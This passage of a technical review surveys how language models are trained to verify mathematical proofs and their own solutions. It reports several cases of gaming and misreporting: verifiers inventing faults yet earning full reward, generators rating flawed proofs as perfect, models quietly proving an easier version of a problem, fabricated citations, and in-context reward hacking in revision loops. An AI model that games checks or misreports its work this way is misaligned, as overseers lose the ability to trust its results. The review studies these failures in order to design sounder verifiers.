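The researchers also found a signal before the model had finished writing the answer. A tenth of the way through a part, a probe predicted correctness with 65% accuracy, rising to 79% at the end. But about 77% of the answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUC, which doesn't reward this kind of guessing, also rose towards the end, so the signal did get stronger as the model wrote.

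### LaSeR, a verdict from one token

*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to judge a finished solution without writing anything more. The method uses the probability the model assigns to one particular next token, which is in the model's vocabulary but never used in its text.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose a model earns a reward r for writing a token z as its verdict on a solution y to a question x, and pays a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from its original probabilities p₀. The best probabilities are then

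p(z | x, y) = p₀(z | x, y) × e^(r/β) / Z,

where Z makes them add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r = β × log[p(z | x, y) / p₀(z | x, y)] + β × log Z.

Normally Z is hard to compute. But the original model gives the unused token a probability of only about e^(−23), and with β = 0.1 the reward multiplies this by at most e^10. Z is therefore almost exactly 1, and the last term disappears. The original log-probability is also nearly the same after every solution, so a constant c can replace it:

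score = β × [log p(z | x, y) − c].

During ordinary training on problems with known answers, an extra loss term pushes this score towards 1 after correct solutions and 0 after wrong ones. With c = −23, the token's probability should be about two in a million after a correct solution and one in ten billion after a wrong one. The model almost never writes the token in either case, but a program can easily read the difference between the two probabilities. A score above 0.5 counts as accepting the solution.

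Yang and colleagues measured the verdicts with an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on wrong ones. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B scored 79.6% when trained with the extra term, and 49.2% when trained without it and prompted for a verdict. The lower score isn't necessarily worse than guessing, since a verifier that accepts 95% of correct solutions and rejects 33% of wrong ones would also score 49%. A separate reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 80.0% on the LaSeR model's solutions. In an experiment on general reasoning, LaSeR scored only 65–70% during training.

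So a model can judge its finished solution quite well without a written check. But LaSeR learned its verdicts from an answer key, so this doesn't show that the untrained model already had the information in usable form. The comparison was also with models not trained in verification, so it doesn't show that written checks are redundant. When both kinds of verifier had been trained, GenRM's written checks beat one-word verdicts.

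### What an intervention would have to show

To find out whether a recheck creates information or voices it, researchers would have to step in just before the recheck begins. *FoE* (2026) already divides solutions at these points. Half of the chosen points should follow a right result and half a wrong one. From each point, the model would continue many times under four conditions:

- with its own recheck
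- with no recheck, and no inserted claim that the result is right
- with meaningless filler as long as the recheck
- with a recheck in which the researchers have altered a number.

If rechecks only lengthen solutions, removing them should make no difference. If filler helps as much as a real recheck, the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than from what the model wrote. Changing a number in the recheck tests whether the verdict depends on the written calculation. Suppose the model has answered 1581, and its recheck would have found that 3 × 37 is 111, but the researchers change this to 101. If the model now accepts 1581, it was relying on the calculation. If it still rejects 1581, it must have based its verdict on something else.

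Probes could measure the same thing in bits. Let e₀ be the hidden state just before the recheck, e₁ the state just after it, and Y whether the result is right. In the notation of usable information, the recheck adds

H_V(Y | e₀) − H_V(Y | e₀, e₁).

If this value is close to zero, the recheck contains only information that a probe could already read, whereas a large value means that writing the check made the information available.

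Probes can show that information is present in a model's internal state, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers also need to change that state directly. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, using a model trained on a single arithmetic game. They disabled its self-verification by switching off as few as three *attention heads*, components that carry information forward from earlier text. They found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model.

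If the defence based on hard problems is right, removing rechecks should reduce accuracy most on the hardest questions, once the detector's mistakes are ruled out. To test the effect of training, researchers could take the models that Kang and colleagues trained on many reflections and suppress only the rechecks that come before the first answer. If the models lost their advantage, that would mean they had learned to check earlier; otherwise, the reflections had made them better at solving the problem in the first place.

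## DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to grade its own proofs

Reasoning models usually learn from questions with a known final answer, so their training doesn't directly reward checking work well. In November 2025, DeepSeek introduced DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs, looks for faults in them and grades them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained it first to judge proofs in general and then to judge its own.

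### Right conclusions from bad reasoning

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a short example of a true statement with a bad proof. The statement is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative in that range. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0, p(x) is 1 but the product is −1, because x − 1 is negative. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

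A program that compares final answers can't grade this task, because it has no final answer. Rewording the task to have one wouldn't help much. If a model were asked for the smallest value of p(x) in that range, the same bad argument could lead it to the right answer, 0, and earn the full reward.

Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

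### Teaching a verifier to find real faults

The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from contests, and an earlier DeepSeek model wrote solutions to them. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the solutions. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and gives a score s′. If the experts' score was s, and the verifier has kept to the required format, its reward is

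R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Giving 0.5 to a worthless proof therefore earns 0.5, and giving it 1 earns nothing.

The verifier can earn this reward in full even when its criticism is wrong. Suppose it gives the polynomial proof a 0 but objects only that the proof never shows p to be continuous. The argument doesn't need continuity, so the fault is invented, but the verifier still gets the full reward because the score is right. GenRM had the same weakness in the problem about John and Jim's ages. It matters more here because a generator that uses the criticism to revise its proof will fix the invented fault and leave the real one.

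To close the loophole, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, looking at whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the score. Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, a model that judges whether the faults reported by a verifier are real. Its grade, R_meta, became another factor in the verifier's reward:

R_verifier = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

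If the meta-verifier gives an analysis 0 for reporting invented faults, the verifier's whole reward is now 0, even when its score for the proof is right. Meta-verification should be easier than finding faults, because the analysis already identifies what to check. For the objection about continuity, the meta-verifier only has to check whether the argument uses continuity anywhere.

On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the rise may therefore come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. In a later test, covered in the next section, a substitute meta-verifier helped little.

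### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The verifier's scores then served as rewards for training a generator. The generator could improve a proof when given the verifier's criticism. But when it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the generator gives itself, and q the meta-verifier's grade for the written self-assessment. For a response in the right format, the reward is

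R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q.

If q is 1 throughout, the possible rewards include:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A generator that writes a fatally flawed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as fatally flawed and 0 if it rates it as perfect. This doesn't encourage deliberately writing bad proofs and rating them accurately, because even a perfect proof that the generator wrongly rates as fatally flawed receives 0.76. The generator gets the highest reward by finding and fixing faults before it finishes, which raises both parts of the reward.

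The formula rewards the generator for reporting the more likely score, even when it is only slightly more likely. Suppose the generator assigns probability p to its proof being perfect and 1 − p to its being worthless. Declaring the proof perfect earns 0.24p on average from the second term, and declaring it worthless earns 0.24(1 − p), so the generator should claim perfection whenever p is above one half. The incentive to report a suspected flaw is even weaker if the generator can't locate it, since q depends on naming a real fault.

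Honesty here also means agreement with the verifier. If the generator has noticed a flaw that the verifier misses, admitting it lowers the reward.

### Labelling proofs without experts

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed newly graded proofs to keep up. Grading these by hand took too long, so Shao and colleagues automated it:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each proof.
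2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier judges the report several times, and the report stands if most of these judgments confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault stands, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard it or send it to an expert.

An example shows why both kinds of check are necessary. Suppose an analysis has a 20% chance of finding the real fault in a flawed proof and a 10% chance of inventing one in a correct proof. With 16 independent analyses, the chance of finding the real fault at least once is 97%, but the chance of inventing at least one fault in a correct proof is 81%. Suppose five meta-verifications, each right 80% of the time, then vote on each report. The chance of confirming an invented fault in a correct proof falls to 9%, while the chance of finding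 and confirming the real fault in a flawed one is still 96%.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but don't report the rate of agreement. The danger is a blind spot like the one in Gutiérrez's model. If no analysis ever reports a certain kind of fault, a proof with that fault gets a score of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

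### Sixty-four proofs with 64 checks each

For the hardest problems, the finished model runs a verification-refinement loop, in which it repeatedly criticises and revises its proofs. It starts by writing 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses in total. In every round, it keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults. It then writes one revised proof from each of the 512 pairs. The loop ends when a proof passes all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds.

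If each of the 64 checks independently has just a 10% chance of finding the fault in a flawed proof, the proof has about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. But the search produces so many proofs that a flawed one may still pass. Among 512 such proofs, the chance that at least one passes is 45%. Correct proofs can also be rejected. If the verifier wrongly reports a fault in 1% of its checks, a correct proof has only a 53% chance of passing all 64.

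### Who graded the results

Mathematicians graded some of the results, and the system's own verifier graded the others:

| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025, 6 problems | Experts | 5 solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | Experts | 4 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate contest, 12 problems | Experts | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points |
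| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Better than Google's IMO gold-medal model on the easier half, competitive on the harder half |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | Own verifier | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | Own verifier | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs up to seven times |

The expert grades are much stronger evidence than the comparison on the 91 problems, which favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because it had learned to write proofs that its verifier grades highly, while GPT-5 and Gemini had not. The best human score on the Putnam that year was 90. However, the two 2024 contests had been public for about a year, and the model's training data may have included some of their solutions.

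The contests also test, on a small scale, how well the model judges its own proofs. Experts considered 20 of the 24 problems fully solved, and all 20 proofs had passed their 64 checks. On the other four, the model usually pointed out the real faults in its proofs.

### Provers and verifiers for research mathematics

Contest problems have short solutions that rely on standard theorems, but a research proof can run to dozens of pages and draw on a large literature. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which divides the work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Gemini and working in ordinary language. Its designers found that the model identified flaws it had missed earlier once they separated the finished proof from the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that training may encourage models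 to bluff, or that a long chain of thought makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

Aletheia often reports failure instead of giving a proof, so mathematicians have fewer bad proofs to read. It answered 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems and scored 96% on those. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises and got over 82% of those right, so it solved about half the set. According to a separate 2026 report by Feng and colleagues, most of the expert assessors accepted six of its solutions to FirstProof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research, though they disagreed about one.

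Some mistakes get past Aletheia's verifier. The model still invented citations when it had access to web search. Extensive training in using such tools made invented papers much rarer, but the model still cited real papers for results that they don't contain. InfoQ (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that Aletheia is more prone to errors than human experts, even with the verifier.

*QED* (An, Ye et al., 2026) describes an open-source system designed to address failures like these. In early attempts, one model wrote proofs and checked them in separate calls, and it often overlooked subtle flaws in its own work. Models also changed the problem, for instance by strengthening an assumption, and then proved the easier version. QED's verifier therefore first compares the proven claim with the original problem word by word. It then checks that the proof is complete, that every cited theorem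 exists and applies, and that the parts of the argument fit together. It checks the individual steps last. The prover has to mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full, because it would otherwise only sketch the hard half of a result after proving the easy half in detail.

Seven experts or expert groups supplied 18 unsolved research projects, and QED solved five. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, QED wrote 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, all of which experts confirmed.

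An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but it is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong. The true share could be as high as 16% if the 17 proofs were independent, and several came from the same projects, so it could be higher. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 proofs that QED rejected were correct. Still, it suggests that a model can check its own work reliably when the checks are separate and specific enough.

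A verifier's mistakes do more damage in a system that builds on accepted results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes one such system, Danus, which Liu helped develop. Several agents each work on a small part of a problem, and only the verifier can add their results to a shared graph of facts. In one five-day run, the graph grew to 3,157 facts, of which the final proof needed 499. Any false fact the verifier accepts can become a premise for later facts. When someone discovers the error, the system removes that fact and everything that depends on it.

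### Rejecting a proof for a single fault

A vote is a poor way to combine checks of a proof, because most checks may miss a subtle fault. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding it. Among seven independent checks, the chance that at least four find it is only 13%, but the chance that at least one does is 92%. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, therefore reject a proof if any check finds a fault. (Montgomery and colleagues used the same name for their unrelated rule about rare answers.)

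Their most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a fault. They tested it with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad solutions that people had graded. A single check accepted 92% of the correct solutions and about 34% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. With up to seven checks, it accepted 85% of the correct solutions and 18% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 4.6.

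Many of the proofs that the strict rule seems to reject wrongly do contain errors. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and human graders had accepted. Nine had critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and only two of GPT-5's objections were nonsense. For a smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Human grades are therefore an imperfect standard for judging a strong verifier, and a weak verifier's invented faults need to be filtered out.

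OSVerify, another system that Liu describes, adds such a filter. One agent proposes faults and another judges whether each is real and serious, much like DeepSeek's meta-verifier. Its developers measured how many invalid proofs each method caught while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. On 200 contest solutions, a single check by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b caught 54% of the invalid proofs, a vote over 16 checks caught 69%, and OSVerify caught 85%. Only 37 of the solutions are valid, so the 5% limit allows one wrong rejection, and a few unusual proofs could change these figures a lot. On attempts at research problems from FirstProof, the vote caught 36% and OSVerify caught 58%.

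A verifier can also miss a fault because a proof is long. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite the proof as a set of small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check each one separately. In one olympiad proof, an early lemma showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it had shown that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. This kind of slip stands out when the later module's premises are written down. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors had later corrected, this method found more of the errors than checking each paper as a whole.

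### Training labels from a formal checker

The verifiers described so far learned from people's grades or from other models' judgments. A third source of feedback is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof, so it is a sound verifier of whatever the code states.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. A model writes each step twice, once in words and once in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version works. Every step before the first one that fails in Lean gets the label "correct", and the rest get "incorrect". Sometimes the mathematics is sound and only the Lean code is faulty, so a second model reads the error message and tries to remove such cases. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without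 human grading.

The verifier trained on these labels reads only the text. Part of its reward depends on which steps it marks as wrong, so inventing a fault in the wrong step lowers its reward. This narrows the loophole in DeepSeek's first reward without using a meta-verifier, although the verifier could still mark the right step for the wrong reason.

Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of 200 held-out proofs. Training on the Lean labels raised this to 74.7%, compared with 60.3% for training on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human-labelled steps. The Lean-trained verifier also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. But when choosing among 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for picking at random.

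The labels are also less reliable than the Lean kernel. In the two most common classes of error, Claude Opus 5 judged that 26 of 60 steps labeled as wrong were sound. In those 26 cases, Lean had correctly rejected the code, but the second model had mistaken a coding problem for a mathematical one.

### What machine-checked proofs leave to check

By late 2026, many important AI proofs came with a Lean version. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Lean version has about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. On 21 November, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof after running several independent checkers. A natural-language verifier could add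 nothing useful to their check of the individual steps.

But the kernel doesn't check whether the code states the intended theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the organisations certified the statement as well as the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a less careful project, in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition. Someone still has to read the statement and definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

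A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate the faulty polynomial proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation instead, so Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong. They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the paper's estimate is false, but a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere has to check the written argument rather than rely on the Lean code.

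Translation can also make a correct proof appear wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean. The system rarely accepted a faulty proof, but it reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs.

Many proofs have no formal version, partly because Lean's library doesn't yet cover much of modern research. OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October, and Liu reports that about half were unverified at the time. Within days, the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that it checked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held.

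Written checks are also useful while a model is still searching for a proof, when translating every failed attempt into Lean would take a lot of time and compute. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of check on an open algebra problem from 2014 in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. One agent, Rethlas, wrote and revised a proof in words until its verifier accepted it. A second agent, Archon, then translated the proof into Lean and had to fill several substantial gaps that the written check had missed.

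## Training one model both to solve and to check

DeepSeek needed mathematicians to grade the faults its verifier reported, because an answer key can show that a solution is wrong but not where the error is. In the theatre example, the key shows that 1581 is wrong but not that the error is in 3 × 37. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a verifier to give useful feedback without human grades.

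### Learning from a copy that has the solution

Mistakes are easier to find when there is a correct solution to compare against. Gemini was given one when it wrote the checks used to train GenRM. Wu and Raghunathan have a model learn from a copy of itself that is also given a correct solution.

The *teacher* is the model with the question x, an attempted solution y and a reference solution y* in its prompt. The *student* is the same model with only x and y. Each produces a text z, made up of a verdict and feedback. Training minimises

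L = L_match + λ × L_verdict.

L_match is the average, over the generator's attempts, of

D(p_student(z | x, y), p_teacher(z | x, y, y*)).

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. Suppose the feedback so far reads "The mistake is in the product". The student gives the continuations "3 × 37" and "40 × 37" a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is about 0.10, and training moves the student towards "3 × 37". L_verdict is a standard reinforcement-learning term that rewards verdicts matching the answer key, and λ sets its weight. After training, the student works without a reference.

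During training, the student writes the feedback, and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next word. Wu and Raghunathan also tried having the teacher write the feedback and training the student to copy it, but this didn't help. Their explanation is that a student trained on the teacher's text goes wrong once its own feedback differs from anything the teacher would have written.

### Twenty rounds of checking and revising

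In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B was both generator and verifier in a verification-refinement loop of up to 20 rounds. The researchers tested it on two sets of about 150 competition mathematics problems. On the "hard" set, Qwen3-8B had solved each problem at least once in 32 attempts but less than 20% of the time. On the "hardest" set, it had never succeeded. They split questions from SciKnowEval, a benchmark covering chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, in the same way. Accuracy on the science questions, in percent, was:

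| Model | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no checking | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained self-checks | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no checking | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, no checking | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The score without checking is above zero on the hardest questions because a model that fails a problem 32 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds 2% of the time, it has a 52% chance of failing 32 times in a row.

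The gain from the trained verifier is very large, but part of it may not come from diagnosing mistakes. If a question has four options and the generator keeps choosing the same wrong one, a verifier that only rejects this choice leaves three, and a random guess among them is right a third of the time. The comparison with larger models also gives the loop an advantage, since those models had one attempt each and the 8-billion-parameter model had up to 21.

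The mathematics gains were smaller. Qwen3-32B solved 17.8% of the hard set and 2.7% of the hardest set in one attempt. On the hard set, the loop reached 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On the hardest set, it reached 5.5% with the trained verifier. The paper's headline claim that accuracy roughly doubled can therefore apply only to the hardest set.

Among other ways of training the verifier, rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly, and adding a meta-verifier, as DeepSeek had done, had little effect. But the researchers didn't have DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, so this is a weak test of DeepSeek's method.

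Small models could learn to check a larger model's work. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the 8-billion-parameter generator scored 26.4% on the hard mathematics problems, almost as high as with the full-sized verifier. With a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier, it scored 21.7%, about the same as with the untrained 8-billion-parameter verifier. Before training, neither small model's checks were better than the generator's own.

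### Rising scores with no rise in accuracy

Wu and Raghunathan also plotted the verifier's scores against true accuracy in each round. With the untrained verifier, the scores kept rising while accuracy stalled. Researchers call this *in-context reward hacking* because it happens within a conversation, without changing the model's weights.

The trained verifier's scores followed accuracy much more closely. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the solutions the trained one accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

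Accepted answers were also more likely to be correct in later rounds, which suggests that the revisions themselves were improving. If the generator had merely guessed again after each rejection, the loop would have tended to finish the easier problems early, because correct answers to them turn up sooner. Later acceptances would then have come from harder problems, where more of the accepted answers are wrong.

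### What feedback adds to a verdict

A better verifier could help the loop by stopping it at the right time or by identifying what the generator should fix. To separate these effects, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones and varied only the feedback. In the baseline, the generator received only the message that its solution appeared to be incorrect. On the hard mathematics problems, feedback from the untrained verifier raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over this baseline, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

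So feedback is useful even when the verdicts are perfect. In the GPT-4 experiments, by contrast, guessing again did about as well on most puzzles as revising in response to a critique. The trained verifier improves only modestly on the untrained one, and the experiment doesn't compare that improvement with the benefit of better verdicts.

In one of the paper's examples, a sequence begins 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The problem asks for the whole-number part of the limit. The generator averaged the first 2020 terms and answered 1010. The correct answer is 1347, because the larger starting numbers count for more: 1 enters only one of the later averages, while 2020 enters 2020 of them. The untrained verifier accepted 1010. The trained verifier rejected it, and its feedback identified the false assumption that the limit is the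 plain average.

In another example, the trained verifier correctly rejected a solution, but its feedback made no sense. The problem involves a watch that loses 2½ minutes a day and asks for the correction needed when it shows a particular time. The generator treated 140 hours on the slow watch as 140 hours of real time. The trained verifier's feedback called 140 hours the wrong elapsed time, then calculated the correct elapsed time as 140 hours. The untrained verifier also rejected the solution, but its explanation ended by calling the answer correct.

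Several of the trained verifier's other comments are vague, such as that the argument isn't rigorous or that the correct approach uses coordinate geometry. A student model that imitates a teacher that can see the solution may learn to write as if it had seen the solution too, even when it hasn't found the mistake.

### How often a reference reveals the mistake

The method depends on the teacher's ability to find faults when it has the reference. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models can do this. The researchers gave models the reference along with wrong solutions to logic puzzles and competition problems, and asked them to quote each mistake. Other models had already marked the real errors. Qwen3-8B quoted a sentence within five sentences of a real error in 22–27% of the solutions, and Qwen3-1.7B in 18–21%.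 GPT-5.2 did so in 57–67%, although it had helped to confirm which errors were real.

Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the small models' failures mainly to bad formatting and inexact quotation, but that can't explain Qwen3-8B's results on the logic puzzles. Nearly all its critiques there had the right format and 96% of its quotations were exact, yet it came near a real error only 26% of the time.

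*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) also found that a reference solution helps models locate the wrong step more accurately, but most still struggle. A corrected version of the student's own solution usually helped more, presumably because it is easier to compare with the original. *Cliff* (2026) reported more encouraging results. With a verified reference, its teacher judged solutions correctly more than 90% of the time and located the first mistake to within about three sentences on average. An incorrect reference made both results worse.

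Self-trained verification needs a teacher that finds mistakes more reliably than the student, even if it misses some. But another result from Maniparambil and colleagues raises doubt about how much the teacher can pass on. They compared asking a model to write a critique with only measuring the probabilities it assigns to each next word of an existing solution. Adding the reference to the prompt changed these probabilities hardly any more at the mistakes than elsewhere. When they added a critique by GPT-5.2 instead, the shift at the mistakes was 0.75 to 0.99 standard deviations larger than at comparable error-free passages.

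Their explanation is that finding a mistake requires a search, which a model can do by writing but not by assigning probabilities to someone else's text. Wu and Raghunathan's teacher also only assigns probabilities, but to the student's feedback rather than the solution. If the student's feedback starts in the wrong place, the teacher may have little chance to redirect it. This could be one reason the verdicts in the examples are better than the diagnoses.

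### Training the generator inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then kept the trained verifier fixed and trained the generator. In each episode, the generator wrote a solution, received feedback, revised the solution, and earned a reward if its final answer matched the key. They started from a version of Qwen3-8B that had already stopped improving under standard reinforcement learning.

As expected, the generator got better at using feedback. Its first attempts, made without a verifier, also improved, with accuracy rising from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra training steps without the loop brought no gain.

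A likely reason is that the loop produces successes on problems where ordinary training finds none. Standard methods sample a group of attempts at each problem and give attempt i the credit

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and no attempt gets credit. When the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. If feedback raises the success rate to 10%, that share falls to 43%. The model can then learn from corrected solutions, and the same reasoning may start to appear in its first attempts.

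To find out how much of the gain depended on reference solutions, the researchers trained the generator in other ways. The accuracies below, in percent, are averages over the two sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Reference solutions used? | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | No | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| In the loop, with the model's own checks | No | 29.8 | 39.4 |
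| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | Yes | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | Yes | 31.2 | 43.3 |

About four fifths of the improvement in first attempts remained when the model checked its own work and the process used no reference solutions. Wu and Raghunathan conclude that the loop accounts for most of that improvement and that the trained verifier matters more over many rounds of revision.

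Without the reference solutions, training still relies on outside information, because the answer key determines every reward, including in the version with self-checks. The full method uses the key both to train the verifier's verdicts and to reward the generator, and it uses reference solutions to shape the feedback. The model's own checks only help it reach answers that match the key and are therefore rewarded.

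The researchers also tested whether revision does more than select among answers the generator would have given anyway. They compared r rounds of revision with r + 1 independent attempts, from which the verifier chose one it accepted. Revision did better for the original Qwen3-8B and for the generator trained in the loop. Independent attempts did better for the generator trained only with standard reinforcement learning, perhaps because it had never learned to use feedback. The trained verifier improved both methods for all three generators.

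The loop-trained generator's pass@k generally rose during the first ten rounds. At large k it eventually peaked and fell, and the peak came later for harder problems. This is better than what Song and colleagues found for training on self-checked answers, where pass@k at large k fell from one round to the next.

Training can also use the feedback text directly. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to solve problems as it would with extra material in its prompt. On a test of 30 problems, the model reached 30.56% after training with a reference solution as the extra material, and 35.83% after training with a critique that copied the model's correct steps and rewrote the faulty ones. Standard training on right-or-wrong rewards reached 19.72%.

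The reference solution pushed the model to change even its correct steps, because they differed from the reference in wording and approach, whereas the critique pushed it to change mainly the wrong steps. However, a much larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques with access to the reference solution, and the researchers reported each method's best score from any point in training. The critique's 5-point advantage over the reference solution amounts to fewer than two problems.

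### Learning to check with only an answer key

Some researchers train a single model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions, using only an answer key. In these studies, training on both tasks raised problem-solving scores by about 1 to 4 points on average over training on solving alone.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, began with a more extreme experiment. They trained Qwen2.5 models only to judge whether their own answers were right, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch and no reward for solving anything. They then compared these models with ones trained only to solve, and with ones that alternated between the two tasks. Average accuracy at solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was:

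| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to check | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

Training the model to check answers was about as useful as training it to solve problems. Both kinds of training use the same answer key. A model usually has to work through a problem to judge an answer reliably, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards correct reasoning.

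The models trained to check also wrote much shorter solutions, averaging 1,152 tokens at 7 billion parameters, compared with 4,458 for the models trained to solve. Chen and colleagues think that these models check only when something looks wrong and so avoid needless rechecks. As evidence, they report that when GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in partly finished solutions, the model trained to check recovered more often than the others. The averages don't show that training on checking did worse in some cases. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.7% of the problems after training on checking and 18.1% after training on solving.

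The paper's other main claim is that learning to solve doesn't improve checking, but the evidence for this is mixed. The researchers had each model judge solutions written by a DeepSeek model. Training on solving barely changed the smallest model's accuracy and lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's by 4.6 points. But it raised the largest model's accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, nearly as much as training on checking did.

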